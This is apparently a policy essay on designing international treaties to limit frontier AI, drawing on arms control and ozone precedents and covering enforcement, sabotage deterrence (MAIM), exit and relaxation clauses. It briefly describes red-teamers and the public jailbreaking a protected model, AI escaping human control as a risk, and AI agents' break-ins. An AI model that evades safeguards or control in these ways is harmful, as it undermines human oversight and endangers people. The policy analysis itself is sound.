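The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other countries was designed to leave time to respond to a breach. Iran promised not to enrich uranium above 3.67% and to keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. It also removed about two thirds of its centrifuges. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, instead of two or three months. A dispute over access to a suspected site could last no more than 24 days, which would leave most of the year for a response.

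The 2015 Iran nuclear deal set the penalty for a serious breach in advance. If one of the parties reported such a breach to the Security Council, the United Nations sanctions that the deal had lifted would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not protect Iran from the sanctions. This arrangement had much the same effect as ending the veto, which Baruch had demanded in 1946.

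The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was designed mainly to handle an Iranian violation, but the United States left first. When President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. The deal included no penalty for the United States. Iran's main remedy was to stop complying too, which it did in stages from 2019. By 2024, the United States estimated that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in one or two weeks.

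In June 2025, when Iran had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, Israel attacked Iran and the United States bombed three of its nuclear sites. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer account for the stockpile. Britain, France and Germany then triggered the return of United Nations sanctions, which took effect in September despite Russian and Chinese objections. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026.

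The Iran deal is good evidence for building a long breakout time and an automatic penalty into a treaty. But the deal also needed a penalty that could hurt the United States. Bombing damaged Iran's plants but made it harder to know where its nuclear material was, so an attack meant to enforce a limit can leave inspectors knowing less.

### Responses to a breach of an AI agreement

Proposals for AI rely on three main responses.

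| Response | Time to take effect | What it may not reach | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade exclusion | Months or years | Chips the violator already has | Members lose trade too and may give up |
| Jointly held off switches | Minutes or hours | Undeclared or altered chips | Members could use the switches as threats in other disputes |
| Sabotage | Days to months | Hidden or well-defended projects | War |

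Trade exclusion works best on countries that don't yet have many chips. The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. It would restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out, and apply sanctions and visa bans if necessary. Few countries could build a leading AI industry under those conditions. But a large violator could keep using the chips it already had, and any breakthrough might help it replace lost imports.

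An off switch could stop a known data centre almost at once, leaving nearly all of the breakout time for detecting the breach. It would also do much less damage than an attack. But a planned violation would probably use other chips, so off switches are most useful against a member that suddenly decides to misuse a declared data centre. Members would have to test the switches regularly, or they might discover in a crisis that the host had disabled them.

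Neither response would reliably stop a secret project in a powerful state. The MIRI draft therefore allows members to disrupt the development of superintelligence if other measures fail. This idea was already controversial. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, wrote in TIME that countries should be prepared to destroy a data centre that violated a moratorium, by airstrike if necessary.

### Threatened sabotage

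In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) centre their plan on sabotage. They expect a state to disable a rival's AI project before it produces superintelligence, because the state would be in danger whether the rival controlled the AI or lost control of it. If both sides know this, neither should try to win outright. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already exists.

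The responses would start with spying, then escalate to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, and then wider hostilities. To reduce the danger, states would explain these steps to each other, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. They would also allow inspections, so that rivals would not attack data centres that only served ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues think that without the threat of force, states would break any treaty limiting AI.

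MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) agrees that states won't passively watch a rival build superintelligence, but doubts that the threat of attack would deter the rival. It finds no clear line that a project must cross on the way to superintelligence. AI takes over AI research gradually, so a developer could keep advancing without ever giving its rival a clear reason to attack. Foreign spies would also have to judge capabilities that the developers themselves often fail to predict. Inspections would help, but a rival might not allow them until it faced a credible threat, and a state can't make a credible threat without knowing what the rival is doing.

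Sabotage might also only delay a project. If each successful attack delays a developer by three months, its rival has to succeed about four times a year to stop progress. *Refining MAIM* mentions war games in which the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's projects and both carried on more slowly. Participants' choices in a few games are weak evidence of how governments would act, but they illustrate how deterrence could fail without either side giving up.

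The political scientist Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr also thinks the threat would be dangerous if governments believed it. Each would watch the other with near paranoia, and a mistaken intelligence report could start a war. In the Cold War, each side could wait because it could still retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM a state that waited too long might lose the ability to respond, so it would have a reason to strike early.

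A state that expects to become weaker may prefer to fight now, and the political scientist Tingley finds that caring more about the future can strengthen this preference. In the repeated game, patience encourages restraint because a patient state cares more about what it would lose later by cheating. When power is about to shift, a patient state that expects to decline also cares more about what it would lose by waiting, so it has more reason to fight now.

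*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that the race itself creates these dangers. Governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so discussing when they would use it is safer. Hendrycks and Khoja also think deterrence can work without a precise line. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. They expect fully automated AI research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene.

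MAIM has been compared to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Both involve attacking a project before it succeeds. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, while the United States and China both have them, and even the bombing of Iran in June 2025 did not settle the dispute over its programme. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over apparently harmless research by a nuclear-armed rival. They add that a government might still take the risk if it saw clear evidence of an intelligence explosion, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

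Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* puts rough numbers on the disagreement. It estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, the essay puts the chance that it would attack American AI projects effectively enough to delay them by six months at 60%, and then the chance that the United States would back down at 60%. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it significantly slows AI. The inputs are guesses, but raising each to 80% would still give only 51%.

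If cyber defence makes data centres too secure for covert sabotage, missiles may be the only threat left. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls this situation dangerously unstable, although it favours deterrence over racing. A government would then face the choice France faced in 1936, between doing nothing and starting a war, but its opponent would have nuclear weapons.

Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while protecting their own and making society more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over preventive attack. Relying on resilience is much safer if AI progress is gradual and neither side can gain a decisive lead. If one side can, resilience may only protect the project that is about to gain it.

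Sabotage is therefore a poor foundation for an agreement, but states will probably keep it as a last resort. An agreement could make it less dangerous by requiring a state to request an urgent inspection before using it, and by giving the accused state a fixed time to shut down the disputed chips. The accused state might use that time to finish its project, so the deadline would have to be shorter than the breakout time.

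### Why stronger enforcement can delay an agreement

If penalties make an agreement more likely to last, they also make its terms more important. Fearon argues that this can give governments a reason to hold out for a better deal.

In Fearon's model, two states can choose either of two agreements. Both prefer either agreement to none, but they have different favourites, and each waits for the other to give in. Suppose a state gets 1 a year from its favourite agreement and nothing from the other, and loses 5 a year while there is no agreement. If neither gives in immediately, they will take an average of one year to agree when they discount the future by 10% a year, and ten years when they discount it by 1%. They wait longer at the lower rate because a state's favourite agreement is worth more in the long run and a year's delay matters less.

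In the model, better inspection can lengthen the wait only indirectly, by making a second agreement enforceable where previously only one was, which gives the states something to argue about. If no agreement is enforceable, they have no reason to negotiate seriously.

Fearon uses the model to explain part of the early Cold War. Inspection was an obstacle in the 1950s, but American leaders also thought they could outlast the Soviet Union. In 1955 the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up this advantage for little in return. Better inspection would not have changed that calculation. American leaders in AI could reason the same way about chips, and Chinese leaders could decide to wait until China made enough of its own.

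The result depends partly on the model allowing only two possible agreements. Real negotiators can offer compromises, and Fearon accepts that some models with many possible offers predict immediate agreement. Other causes of delay, such as domestic politics and technical complexity, are also hard to separate from deliberate waiting.

But negotiators can still use the idea. In the model, states agree sooner if the benefits of cooperating will be short-lived, since they have less to gain by holding out for better terms. Two governments that could not agree on permanent limits to AI might accept strictly enforced limits for two years, because neither would be bound by a bad deal for long.

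## Writing the clauses on duration, amendment and exit

Drafters have to choose how long the limits will last, how the parties can change them and how a party can leave. Limits that last only two years free the parties from a bad deal soon, but they also give every party an expiry date to prepare for. A mistake in an agreement may become permanent if nobody can change the text. An agreement that is easy to leave may not restrain a party that badly wants to break its limits.

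An exit clause can attract members by letting them leave if circumstances change, and a long notice period can stop them from leaving suddenly to exploit the others, according to the research reviewed in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020). But in the economic model of *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018), countries that might later leave do best to cooperate less deeply from the start. In an AI treaty, that could mean a looser limit or fewer inspections.

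### The default rules

If drafters leave these questions open, the default rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties apply. Under Article 54, a party can leave in whatever way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the others consent. If the treaty has no terms on ending or leaving, Article 56 allows a party to leave only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. The party must then give at least twelve months' notice.

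Article 56 was a compromise, as Helfer (2012) explains in *Terminating Treaties*. Humphrey Waldock, one of the lawyers who prepared the convention, wanted to list the kinds of treaty that states could leave, including those on alliances and technical cooperation and those that set up international organisations. He put disarmament treaties on a second list, of treaties that would continue indefinitely. His colleagues could not agree on the lists, so the convention refers vaguely to a treaty's "nature". Under Waldock's scheme, a state could have left a shared AI agency but not a treaty limiting AI, and an agency that also limited AI would have been hard to classify.

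North Korea tested the rule in 1997 by trying to leave the main treaty on civil and political rights, which has no exit clause. The United Nations Secretary-General replied that leaving required the consent of every other party. North Korea apparently accepted this, and in 2000 it submitted an overdue report under the treaty. But writing a report is much easier for a government than giving up a weapon. Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 56 binds states outside the convention, including the United States.

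Article 62 lets a party leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of its consent, and the change radically transforms its remaining obligations. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks a party to an AI treaty could meet this test if a country outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. That seems doubtful because people are already discussing this possibility, so a government could hardly claim it was unforeseen.

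States rarely need these defaults to leave a treaty. Helfer counted 5,416 multilateral agreements registered between 1945 and 2004, and at least one party had left 191 of them. Most exit clauses require six or twelve months' notice but don't require a state to give reasons. Security agreements are less likely to have an exit clause, and more than half of the security agreements in a sample of 142 treaties had none.

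### Changing the limits

The default rule on amendment works badly for an AI treaty. Under Article 40, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. If ten states agreed to lower a training limit and an eleventh refused, the eleventh could still train models up to the old limit while the other ten could not.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a better procedure. If the parties can't reach consensus, a qualified majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already listed, and the new limits also bind those who voted against them. Adding a new chemical requires an ordinary amendment, which governments must ratify. An AI treaty could likewise let a majority lower a threshold but require everyone's consent to restrict a new activity. However, great powers may refuse to let others outvote them on AI because it affects their security, unlike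 the refrigerator coolants covered by the Montreal Protocol.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning battleships that they could hardly afford. In February 1922 they agreed with France and Italy to stop. The text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922), gives these limits:

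| | Battleships kept at first | Long-run battleship limit (tons) | Aircraft carrier limit (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The battleship limits were in the ratio 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. Japan accepted three fifths of the American and British figure partly because all three countries also promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases on most of their Pacific islands. This ban made it harder for the other two to fight near Japan.

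The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns and, with a few exceptions, banned starting any for ten years. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of every battleship the treaty did not let them keep, including those they were still building. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025), a presentation by a publisher of war games, puts the total weight of these ships at more than 1.6 million tons. Navies had six months to make each ship useless for combat and eighteen months to sink it, break it up or turn it into a target.

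Navies then shifted to building cruisers and submarines, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. The treaty also helped them acquire aircraft carriers, which would later replace the battleships it restricted. Each navy could convert two of the battleships it had to scrap into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, which launched aircraft against Pearl Harbor in 1941.

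The drafters expected some of this and required a conference after eight years to consider new technology. Any party could call one earlier if a change of circumstances affected its security. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930 and titled *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the halt in battleship building to the end of 1936. It also limited the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the United States, Britain and Japan. If one of the three felt threatened by shipbuilding in a country outside those limits, it could exceed its own limit after explaining why, and the other two could then build more in proportion. Historians call this an escalator clause.

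No party could leave the Washington treaty before the end of 1936, though it could be suspended in wartime. From then on, any party could end the treaty for everyone by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. Many of its naval officers had come to see the treaty's ratio as a humiliation. The treaty required a conference within a year of the notice, and Japan walked out of it when the other parties refused it equality.

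Britain laid down two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty expired. That November Japan laid down the *Yamato*, which displaced more than 60,000 tons and had 18-inch guns. The Japanese navy had begun studying the design before Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The two-year notice period gave Japan's rivals time to prepare but did not stop it from leaving.

### Nuclear treaties with and without an end date

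The main nuclear treaties have similar exit clauses but very different terms.

| Treaty | Planned duration | Notice to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, then a decision on extension | 3 months | The parties made it indefinite in 1995 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, with an extension of up to 5 | 3 months | It expired in February 2026 |

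Under all three treaties, a party may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must describe the events, but Helfer explains that under such clauses a party generally judges for itself whether they are serious enough. North Korea invoked the Non-Proliferation Treaty's clause after breaking the treaty, and many parties still don't recognise its exit.

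The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, required its parties to decide by majority after 25 years whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely without a vote. States without nuclear weapons received promises of further disarmament and stronger reviews, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. No such zone exists today, and those states can no longer withhold renewal because the treaty has no end date.

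The ABM Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, arguing that the treaty made it harder to protect against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles. The United States did not claim that a Russian breach had forced it to leave, and the Soviet Union no longer existed. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a separate treaty on nuclear warheads that had never come into force.

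New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The treaty was failing before it expired. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to respect the limits. President Putin offered to keep to them for another year if the United States did the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). President Trump did not accept the offer. He wanted a new treaty that included China, but China refused to take part.

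New START allowed one extension, which the parties used in 2021. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, a senior American arms control official, doubted that a second extension would have been legal and did not want one. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. But the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said an informal extension was hard to imagine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

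The US and Russia agreed in February that arms control talks should start as soon as possible. In late September, Peskov said they should have started "yesterday", DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

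A treaty's expiry does little harm if another arrangement has taken over its functions, as the European Union had when the Coal and Steel Community's fifty-year treaty ended in 2002. New START had no replacement, so its limits ended when it expired, and the government less interested in keeping them did not have to withdraw from the treaty or violate it.

### Conditions for loosening a limit

An AI limit would ideally end because nobody needed it any more. Finke looked for precedents in treaties on warships, nuclear and biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer. Many have time limits or rules for members who want to leave, but none specifies how the parties would know that its purpose had been met. (The appendix has two slips: it gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty six months' notice instead of three, and the Washington treaty a term of 24 years in one place and about 14 in another.)

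Finke uses the term *relaxation condition* for a stated condition for loosening or ending an agreement's limits, and suggests four tests for one. It should be accurate, meaning it is met only when the danger has fallen, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it. Everyone should be able to verify that it has been met. It should preserve enough of each state's sovereignty that governments will sign and comply. It also helps if the condition has worked in earlier treaties. Finke rates seven options, giving accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

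| Option | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Exit after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
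| Conditions set later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

A fixed end date is simple, but the danger may not have fallen by then. If developers expect the agreement to lapse, they can spend its last years preparing to train much larger models. They would also know when to lobby governments against renewal.

The ratings for incidents look generous. One database recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025, of which 211 involved malicious actors, but people often dispute whether the AI or its user caused the harm. Somebody who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents deliberately. A period with few incidents would also show mainly that the permitted models were safe, but the parties need to know about the larger models they have banned.

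A global AI project could let its members slow down without fear of being overtaken. But if the agreement's limit could loosen only after a particular country joined the project, that country could keep the limit in place by staying out. The project would also need its own rules for deciding when to build something dangerous.

Preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. It is the only option that Finke rates highly for accuracy, but nobody has written a satisfactory version. The parties could ask a council of experts whether the risk of catastrophe had fallen far enough, but they might disagree with the council about how to weigh unemployment against human extinction or how cautious to be.

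They could instead ask the council to judge specific achievements. One would be a mathematical proof that an AI system meets its safety requirements, though many developers think this is intractable. Another would be a capable model whose behaviour researchers could fully explain from its inner workings.

A third achievement would be a model that skilled testers could not trick into giving dangerous help. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a protected model, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that loosened its limit after the first result would have done so too soon.

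Finke therefore recommends setting the conditions later. The limit would apply at once and last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to approve these conditions. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the limit by two years or end it.

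This is an *interim agreement*, a first treaty that binds its parties to negotiate a lasting one by a set date. Intelsat's members did this successfully in the 1960s. Finke's model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research and led to the Montreal Protocol two years later. But Finke's agreement would end after five years unless the parties agreed on something else, so a government that wanted to race could just keep rejecting the proposed conditions until then.

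### How much notice a party should give

Finke would let a party leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice. The reasoning is that if an outsider has acquired enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them, members need to be free to respond before the data centre is finished. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale site is twelve months. Four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a set of 86 international agreements, so it would be fairly short but not unusual.

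Other drafts require longer notice. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) would also let a state leave after extraordinary events, but with six months' notice. The draft by Scher and colleagues has unlimited duration and a twelve-month notice period. During that period, the departing state would have to help the others ensure that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. It would give up its right to AI infrastructure, and the others could still act against it if it later tried to build superintelligence.

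The right notice period depends on who is causing the problem. Members want to be free quickly if an outsider is catching up, but if a member is leaving in order to race, the others want as long as possible to dissuade it or prepare. In that second case four months is dangerously short, because a country with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, within two weeks of leaving. It seems better to have an escalator clause for outsiders and a long notice period for members than one compromise notice period for both.

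Finke would drop the exit clause if no outsider could catch up, citing the relative success of the Washington treaty. But that treaty's members also wanted to save money, and it ended at nearly the first opportunity.

### A draft clause for a ten-year AI limit

Another agreement from the Washington conference, reprinted in the *Directory and Chronicle* (1922), was to last ten years and then continue until a party ended it with twelve months' notice. An AI treaty could start from that model, but it could not keep the same numerical limit for ten years. If training became six times more efficient every year, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would allow as much in year ten as 6 × 10³¹ would today. To compensate, the limit would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations, which a single H100 could perform in under 20 seconds. The treaty would have to slow research into more efficient training and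 allow the parties to change what they count.

The clause could read as follows:

1. The limit lasts ten years. It then continues for up to four more, unless the two largest parties agree to end it sooner. After fourteen years it ends unless the parties have ratified a new treaty.
2. A technical panel reviews the limit every year. It may lower the threshold or change the measure, and its decision stands unless both of the largest parties reject it within 60 days.
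3. By the end of year three, the panel proposes relaxation conditions. These take effect once both of the largest parties and two thirds of all parties accept them. While the panel finds that the conditions are met, the threshold rises tenfold every six months.
4. If the panel finds that an outsider is within a year of exceeding the limit, and that no party has helped it, the parties may raise their own limits to the level the outsider is expected to reach.
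5. A party may leave with twelve months' notice and a statement of its reasons. Inspections and limits continue until the notice expires. Any other party may then leave on the same day.

Suppose first that researchers solve the main safety problems in year four. If the parties have already adopted conditions, the panel can raise the threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ at once, to 10²⁶ after six months and to 10²⁷ after a year. Raising it in steps gives the panel a chance to stop if something goes wrong, though it could not undo models that developers had already trained. If the parties have not adopted conditions, both of the largest would have to agree on them before the panel could raise the threshold, and the one that was behind could demand concessions before agreeing.

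In the second case, an outsider is close to exceeding the limit in year six. The members would presumably first press it to join. If that failed, they could raise their limits to match it without any of them leaving the treaty. Britain, the United States and France did something similar in 1938, when Japan would not reveal the size of its new battleships. They raised their maximum from 35,000 tons to 45,000. This preserved their naval treaty but allowed bigger ships, and an AI escalator clause would likewise allow more dangerous models. A member might also secretly send chips to a friendly outsider to trigger the clause, so the panel has to rule that out first.

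Finally, suppose one of the largest parties decides in year seven that it would win a race. It has to give a year's notice under continued inspection, and its rivals can leave on the same day, so it gets no head start in training. But it chose the date, and it may have spent years preparing designs and staff, as Japan did before building the *Yamato*.

The terms that Scher and colleagues propose would deter withdrawal more strongly, because a state that left would have to give up its AI infrastructure. A state could legally agree to this in advance, since treaties can include duties that outlast membership. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing foreign investments for 20 years after a country leaves. But it would be hard to collect the chips from a government that no longer wants the agreement. Scher and colleagues mention keeping important infrastructure in third countries,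 which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left, but states would find that condition much harder to accept at the start.

### Who gains if renewal fails

A party that expects to do well without the limit can use the end date to demand better terms. Suppose renewing the limit on equal terms is worth 3 to each of two states. State A is ahead and expects to get 4 from an open race, while state B expects to get 1. If the limit ends unless both renew it, A can refuse any offer worth less than 4. B could transfer 1.5 to A, perhaps as a larger share of the permitted computing. A would then have 4.5 and B 1.5, which is better for both than a race.

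If the limit continues unless both agree to end it, A can't gain by refusing to vote, but it can still threaten to leave. Staying on equal terms is clearly better for A only if it would lose more than 1 by leaving, through lost trade or lost chips. Automatic renewal therefore achieves little if A can leave with little loss.

For AI, state A would most likely be the United States, which Finke assumes will stay about seven months ahead of China. Companies that wanted to train larger models would also gain if the limit lapsed. Automatic renewal would instead protect the countries that the original terms favoured, much as the indefinite extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty protected the five states that may keep nuclear weapons under it. The draft clause therefore stops automatic renewal after fourteen years, but that only postpones the bargaining.

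Both governments may also expect to win the race. Each would then refuse equal terms, and at least one would be wrong to do so. Negotiators might do better to settle the terms of renewal years before the limit expires, while neither side can be confident of being ahead when it does.

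## Bringing rival states to agree

Two governments that each expect to win a race have little reason to sign a treaty, even a well-designed one. Rivals are more likely to negotiate when they fear the same outcome and neither sees a way to win without unacceptable losses. William Zartman, a scholar of negotiation, calls the second condition a "mutually hurting stalemate" and adds that both sides must see a way out. The idea is easier to apply to past negotiations than to future ones, because nobody can say beforehand how painful a stalemate must be.

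A visible disaster often persuades leaders faster than a forecast does. Agreement is also easier to reach when fewer governments are needed. If each has a 70% chance of accepting the terms, independently of the others, the chance that all of them accept is 49% with two governments and about 4% with nine. Leaders also need enough support at home to ratify an agreement and impose it on their own companies.

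### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments took 13 years to agree on limits. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third, which frightened the public. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, although scientists had not yet established that CFCs had caused the loss.

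The United States had little reason to cheat on the Montreal Protocol. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had cut CFCs, the United States would have gained about $1.4 trillion by doing so. Poorer countries had less reason to join, since many of their people were about to buy their first refrigerators, which used CFCs.

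The Montreal Protocol made it expensive for countries to stay out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later stopped exporting to them. Suppose staying out saves a country $3 million a year, but losing access to every foreign market would cost it $10 million a year. If members make up 20% of the world market, staying out costs the country only $2 million, so it does not join. If they make up 40%, staying out costs it $4 million, so it joins, and the next country then has more to lose by staying out. The protocol could not come into force until countries responsible for two thirds of consumption had ratified it. On these figures, a trade ban by that group would have cost an outsider nearly $7 million a year.

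A non-member could avoid the ban by proving that it met the treaty's limits. Taiwan, which could not join because the United Nations does not recognise it as a state, cut its CFC use anyway to protect its exports.

Substitute chemicals made the Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs easier to accept. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had opposed regulation for years but came out for an international limit in 1986. Substitutes would cost more than CFCs, so DuPont could sell them widely only if its competitors also had to give up CFCs. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer members created a fund to help them pay for the change. The fund's budget was to rise from $160 million to $240 million if China and India joined the protocol, and both did by 1992. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the protocol.

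An AI agreement could restrict chips, as the MIRI draft does, much as the Montreal Protocol banned CFC trade with countries that hadn't joined. Those countries could end the ban by joining, but the United States restricts chip exports to China without naming a limit on AI that China could accept to have the restrictions lifted. The restrictions may slow China down, but they don't give it a reason to join an agreement.

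AI has no obvious equivalent of DuPont's CFC substitutes. The nearest is an idea in Forethought's *International AI projects and differential AI development* to restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, particularly the ability to do AI research, and promote helpful ones such as forecasting. Companies would still have something valuable to sell, so they might oppose the limits less. Forethought is unsure whether developers can separate these capabilities, and a model that is good at science in general may well be good at AI research too.

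Violations of the Montreal Protocol could also be corrected before they did much harm. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell again, and the six years of cheating delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. Such slow detection would be more dangerous under an AI treaty, because six years of secret development could decide who won the race.

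### After the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A letter from Khrushchev offering a settlement took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy. Eight months later the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, usually called the hotline. American leaders used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent misunderstandings, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

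The crisis also made talks on banning nuclear tests, which had begun in 1958, more urgent. Many people already wanted a ban because fallout was contaminating milk. The main obstacle was inspection. American negotiators wanted at least seven visits a year to check whether tremors came from underground tests, and Khrushchev would accept no more than three. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators finished a treaty in ten days by leaving out underground tests. Each side could detect tests elsewhere with its own instruments.

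The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, after Kennedy assured military leaders that underground testing would continue. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty reduced fallout and showed that the two governments could make a deal, but it hardly slowed the arms race.

The Cuban missile crisis may even have intensified the arms race. A Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, told the American negotiator John McCloy that the United States would never be able to treat his country that way again. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States. China, which had no part in the test-ban talks, denounced the resulting treaty as an attempt to preserve the nuclear powers' monopoly and tested its own bomb in October 1964.

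The table compares the two cases with advanced AI.

| Condition | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Test ban, 1963 | Advanced AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fear | Skin cancer and crop damage | Nuclear war and fallout | Accidents and loss of control, though each side also fears falling behind |
| Balance or costly stalemate | Not needed, since the largest user gained by acting alone | The United States led, but could not win a nuclear war at a tolerable cost | The United States leads, and China still hopes to catch up |
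| Visible disaster | Ozone hole | Near-war over Cuba | Break-ins by AI agents |
| Few necessary parties | A small group of producers | Three | Two, and the countries that make chips |
| Support at home | Strong, including from DuPont | Strong, once underground tests were exempt | Divided in the United States |

AI clearly meets only the condition about the number of parties. The test ban suggests that rivals can still reach a narrow agreement when the balance between them is uneven, because such an agreement does little to change it. A cap on AI training would change that balance much more.

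AI has already caused some near misses. War on the Rocks mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly led to war between the United States and China in spring 2026, during American operations against Iran. Most people have never heard of this incident, so it is unlikely to influence politics as much as the Cuban missile crisis did.

### The Trump–Xi summits of 2026

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Late that night the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another meeting by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super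 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, announced the same two commitments but called the technology artificial intelligence (*Urgent*, 2026).

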